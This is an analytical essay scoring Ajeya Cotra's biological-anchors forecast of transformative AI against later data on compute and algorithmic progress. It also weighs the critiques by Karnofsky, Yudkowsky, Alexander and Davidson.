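Evidence since 2021 favours Karnofsky on whether the method works. Epoch AI reports that models that do not reason at length before answering have gained about 6 points a year on its capabilities index, so they did not level off soon after GPT-3. But even these models had better data and training than GPT-3. Nobody has scaled up the exact 2020 recipe, and it might have stalled.

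Cotra's cost forecasts also did well, at least compared with the alternatives. In 2022 the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast some of the same quantities. They expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090. By 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters expected for 2024. Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was still far above the cost of any known run, and she had become more doubtful of it herself.

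The premise that somebody will act is harder to assess. Karnofsky acknowledged that, besides computing power, developers need a way to let the AI make a huge number of attempts at the task that matters, and that finding one might be prohibitively difficult. One reader, commenting on Karnofsky's reply, argued that this could be the main obstacle, because language models had a vast amount of existing text to predict and most difficult work has no comparable supply of data. Another reader answered that a company able to spend $10 billion on a training run could hire 2,000 professionals for five years to build the data it lacked, at a tenth of the cost. That would help most where experts can write down examples of good work, and least where success takes years to recognise.

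### Can the figure rule out early AI?

A latest date for transformative AI does not imply an earliest one. Suppose Cotra's route needs 10³⁵ FLOP and nobody can afford that before 2050. Transformative AI could still arrive sooner if someone finds a cheaper method, and an estimate of the known route's cost cannot rule that out.

The brain is evidence against the forecast, because it performs fewer operations as a person grows up than developers already use to train a model. The amount of compute needed is not the obstacle, though researchers may not find an equivalent to the brain's way of learning for a long time, and that way of learning may depend on what evolution built into the brain beforehand.

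Cotra recognised the asymmetry, writing that if her route would work, the model's probabilities should be underestimates. For example, if the model gives a 47% chance by 2050 and there is an independent 30% chance that some other route succeeds by then, the total is 63% (1 − 0.53 × 0.70). However, she thought other considerations roughly cancelled this, and she treated the output as a central estimate. The figure was then no longer a lower bound, and its accuracy depended on her judgement about routes that the model does not contain.

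Karnofsky thought the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%, but he also had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%. The anchors supply only part of the case for that upper limit. Long horizons could make training too expensive by 2036, but he also argued that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data, and he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach in that time. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he described his case against shorter timelines as mostly "a lack of strong affirmative arguments plus a nontrivial burden of proof". These may be fair reasons for doubt, but they concern unknown methods rather than the cost of the known one.

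Yudkowsky had trouble with the same distinction. He maintained both that the figure was worthless and that it was predictably too late. His imaginary opponent objected that an estimate can be predictably too late only if it is at least a rough upper bound. Yudkowsky conceded "some justice to that" and separated the two claims, saying that the biological estimate gives very little information and that he has other reasons to expect AI sooner.

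### The growth rates, scored

In his February 2026 retrospective, Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with later data, using a 2025 report card by John Crox with measurements from Epoch AI. Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it grew 10.7-fold. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be about 30% a year. It was about 200%, which means training became three times as efficient each year. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, although she had been least confident about hardware prices. She also left out a smaller factor, that developers would train their models for longer.

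The effect on the date is easy to work out. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and 10³⁵ is near the middle of Cotra's anchors, so the distance is twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, covering it takes

12 / log₁₀ *g* years

The table starts from 2020 and corrects one error at a time. The expected 2.8-fold growth in physical compute is Alexander's total of 3.6 divided by 1.3.

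| | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithms alone moves the date nine years earlier, compared with four years for correcting physical compute. The last row assumes that growth continues at the measured rate, which rising costs may prevent.

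The expected rate of 3.6 should be treated with caution, because it is also Alexander's figure for the actual growth in physical compute. It may suit the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise especially fast, but her assumptions for the following years give only about 2.4-fold growth a year. At that rate, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 32 years and ends in 2052, the median of her model. The exact match is partly luck, since growth in the model is not constant, but it suggests that the measured rate departs further from her long-run forecast than the table's first row shows.

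Alexander also argues that the choice of anchor made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. He is right about the average, but the neural network anchors alone span seven orders of magnitude, which would take 13 years to cover at 3.6-fold annual growth and 7 years at 10.7-fold. A mistake about the horizon could therefore have thrown the forecast off as much as the mistake about algorithms did.

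### Where the 30% came from

Cotra acknowledged that this estimate was weak. She wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and said that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six leading models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

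That is a gain of 68% a year. Cotra reduced it because AlexNet's task was narrow and had a clear score, so researchers could work on it directly. They could not work directly on transformative AI because it did not exist yet, and progress on it might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. The reduction was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the rest came from the data she used.

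According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the large efficiency gains there, but they had far more room to improve at the frontier of AI.

The largest error in the forecast was thus in how fast new inventions would arrive. Cotra didn't try to list all the improvements of the next five years, which nobody could have done in 2020. She assumed a rate, as anyone who extends a trend has to do, but based it on poor evidence. To get the date nearly right, she would have needed better measurements of algorithmic progress, but she wouldn't have needed to describe any future method.

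Some of the progress missing from the forecast may not have come from new ideas. Much of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues traced up to 2023 came from the transformer, a method Cotra already knew, but she could not yet see how much more efficient it would look at larger scales.

In 2021, Yudkowsky had already questioned the assumption that better algorithms halve the compute required only every two to three years. At that rate, he argued, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice as much compute, without the transformer or any technique invented after 2017. They should also have been able to play professional-level Go with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. He found both conclusions absurd. He did not test either one, but the later measurements suggest he was right to think the assumed rate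 too slow.

Others also identified the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model mostly repackaged the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned in passing that its algorithmic forecast depended on a single paper about image classifiers. The second point turned out to matter more. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, now of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised the model for using single values for such rates. Effective compute would take 32 years to grow by the twelve orders of magnitude at 2.4-fold a year, but only 12 years at 10-fold, so a forecaster unsure of the rate would have had to consider that whole range. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

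### Davidson's update

In 2023 Tom Davidson, whose semi-informative priors had used much less information, extended Cotra's model in another report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. That increase would take about 7 years if effective compute grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, and about 4 years at 10.7-fold.

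In Davidson's model, rates of progress rise instead of staying constant, because AI that can do part of the research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, which leads to better AI. Alexander reports that this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. This feedback cannot explain why progress up to 2025 was faster than Cotra expected, because AI had barely begun to speed up research by then.

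Crox's version of Davidson's model, which uses newer data, moves the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to corrected growth rates, but faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the date only to late 2034. Most of the remaining shift came from a lower estimate of the compute required. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and inferred that full automation was closer than Davidson had thought. The 2.5% figure is a rough judgement, so the 2030 date has weaker support than the measured growth rates.

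### Yudkowsky's either-or argument

Yudkowsky had also argued that Cotra's date would be wrong whichever way AI developed. If AGI came in 2040, its makers would get there "via some route that you don't know how to take". If it came in 2025, they might use a route that some researchers already knew, but then the model would have been wrong about the cost. Alexander reads this as an argument that AGI would come before 2050, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers looking for something better would find it in the meantime. He thinks deep learning did succeed quickly, so Yudkowsky's reasoning was "basically on the mark" even though no new paradigm had appeared.

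The two options do not cover every case, because deep learning could have stalled without a successor. Suppose someone in 2021 gave deep learning a 40% chance of producing AGI well before 2050, and gave a new approach a 30% chance of doing so if deep learning failed. The total would be 58% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30). With 20% for each, it would be 36%. The argument is a reason to count both routes, but whether their combined probability favours an early date depends on numbers that Yudkowsky declined to state.

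Yudkowsky also deserves less credit for the outcome than Alexander gives him. He thought GPT models would probably level off soon, so on Alexander's account, the possibility he considered less likely is the one that occurred. An either-or argument can still be sound when that happens, because it is meant to hold under either possibility. But a forecaster who had expected deep learning to keep improving would have been right for a better reason.

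Alexander's claim that the paradigm did not change depends on how one counts methods. He acknowledges a break in the trend around 2024, when models began to use much more computation while answering, but he does not consider it the kind of insight that Yudkowsky had in mind. Epoch AI's figures of 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without them suggest that the change was important, though they exaggerate its effect because developers moved their best people and most of their effort to reasoning models. Still, someone who counts a new training procedure as a new method could say that both branches came partly true.

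The evidence so far refutes Cotra's assumption about algorithms, but it does not yet show that her median of 2050 was wrong, because transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that superintelligence would come in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not intervene. But in spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming that it comes this century. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, Cotra's median will have been about 20 years too late, but it will have been correct as the kind of bound that Karnofsky described.
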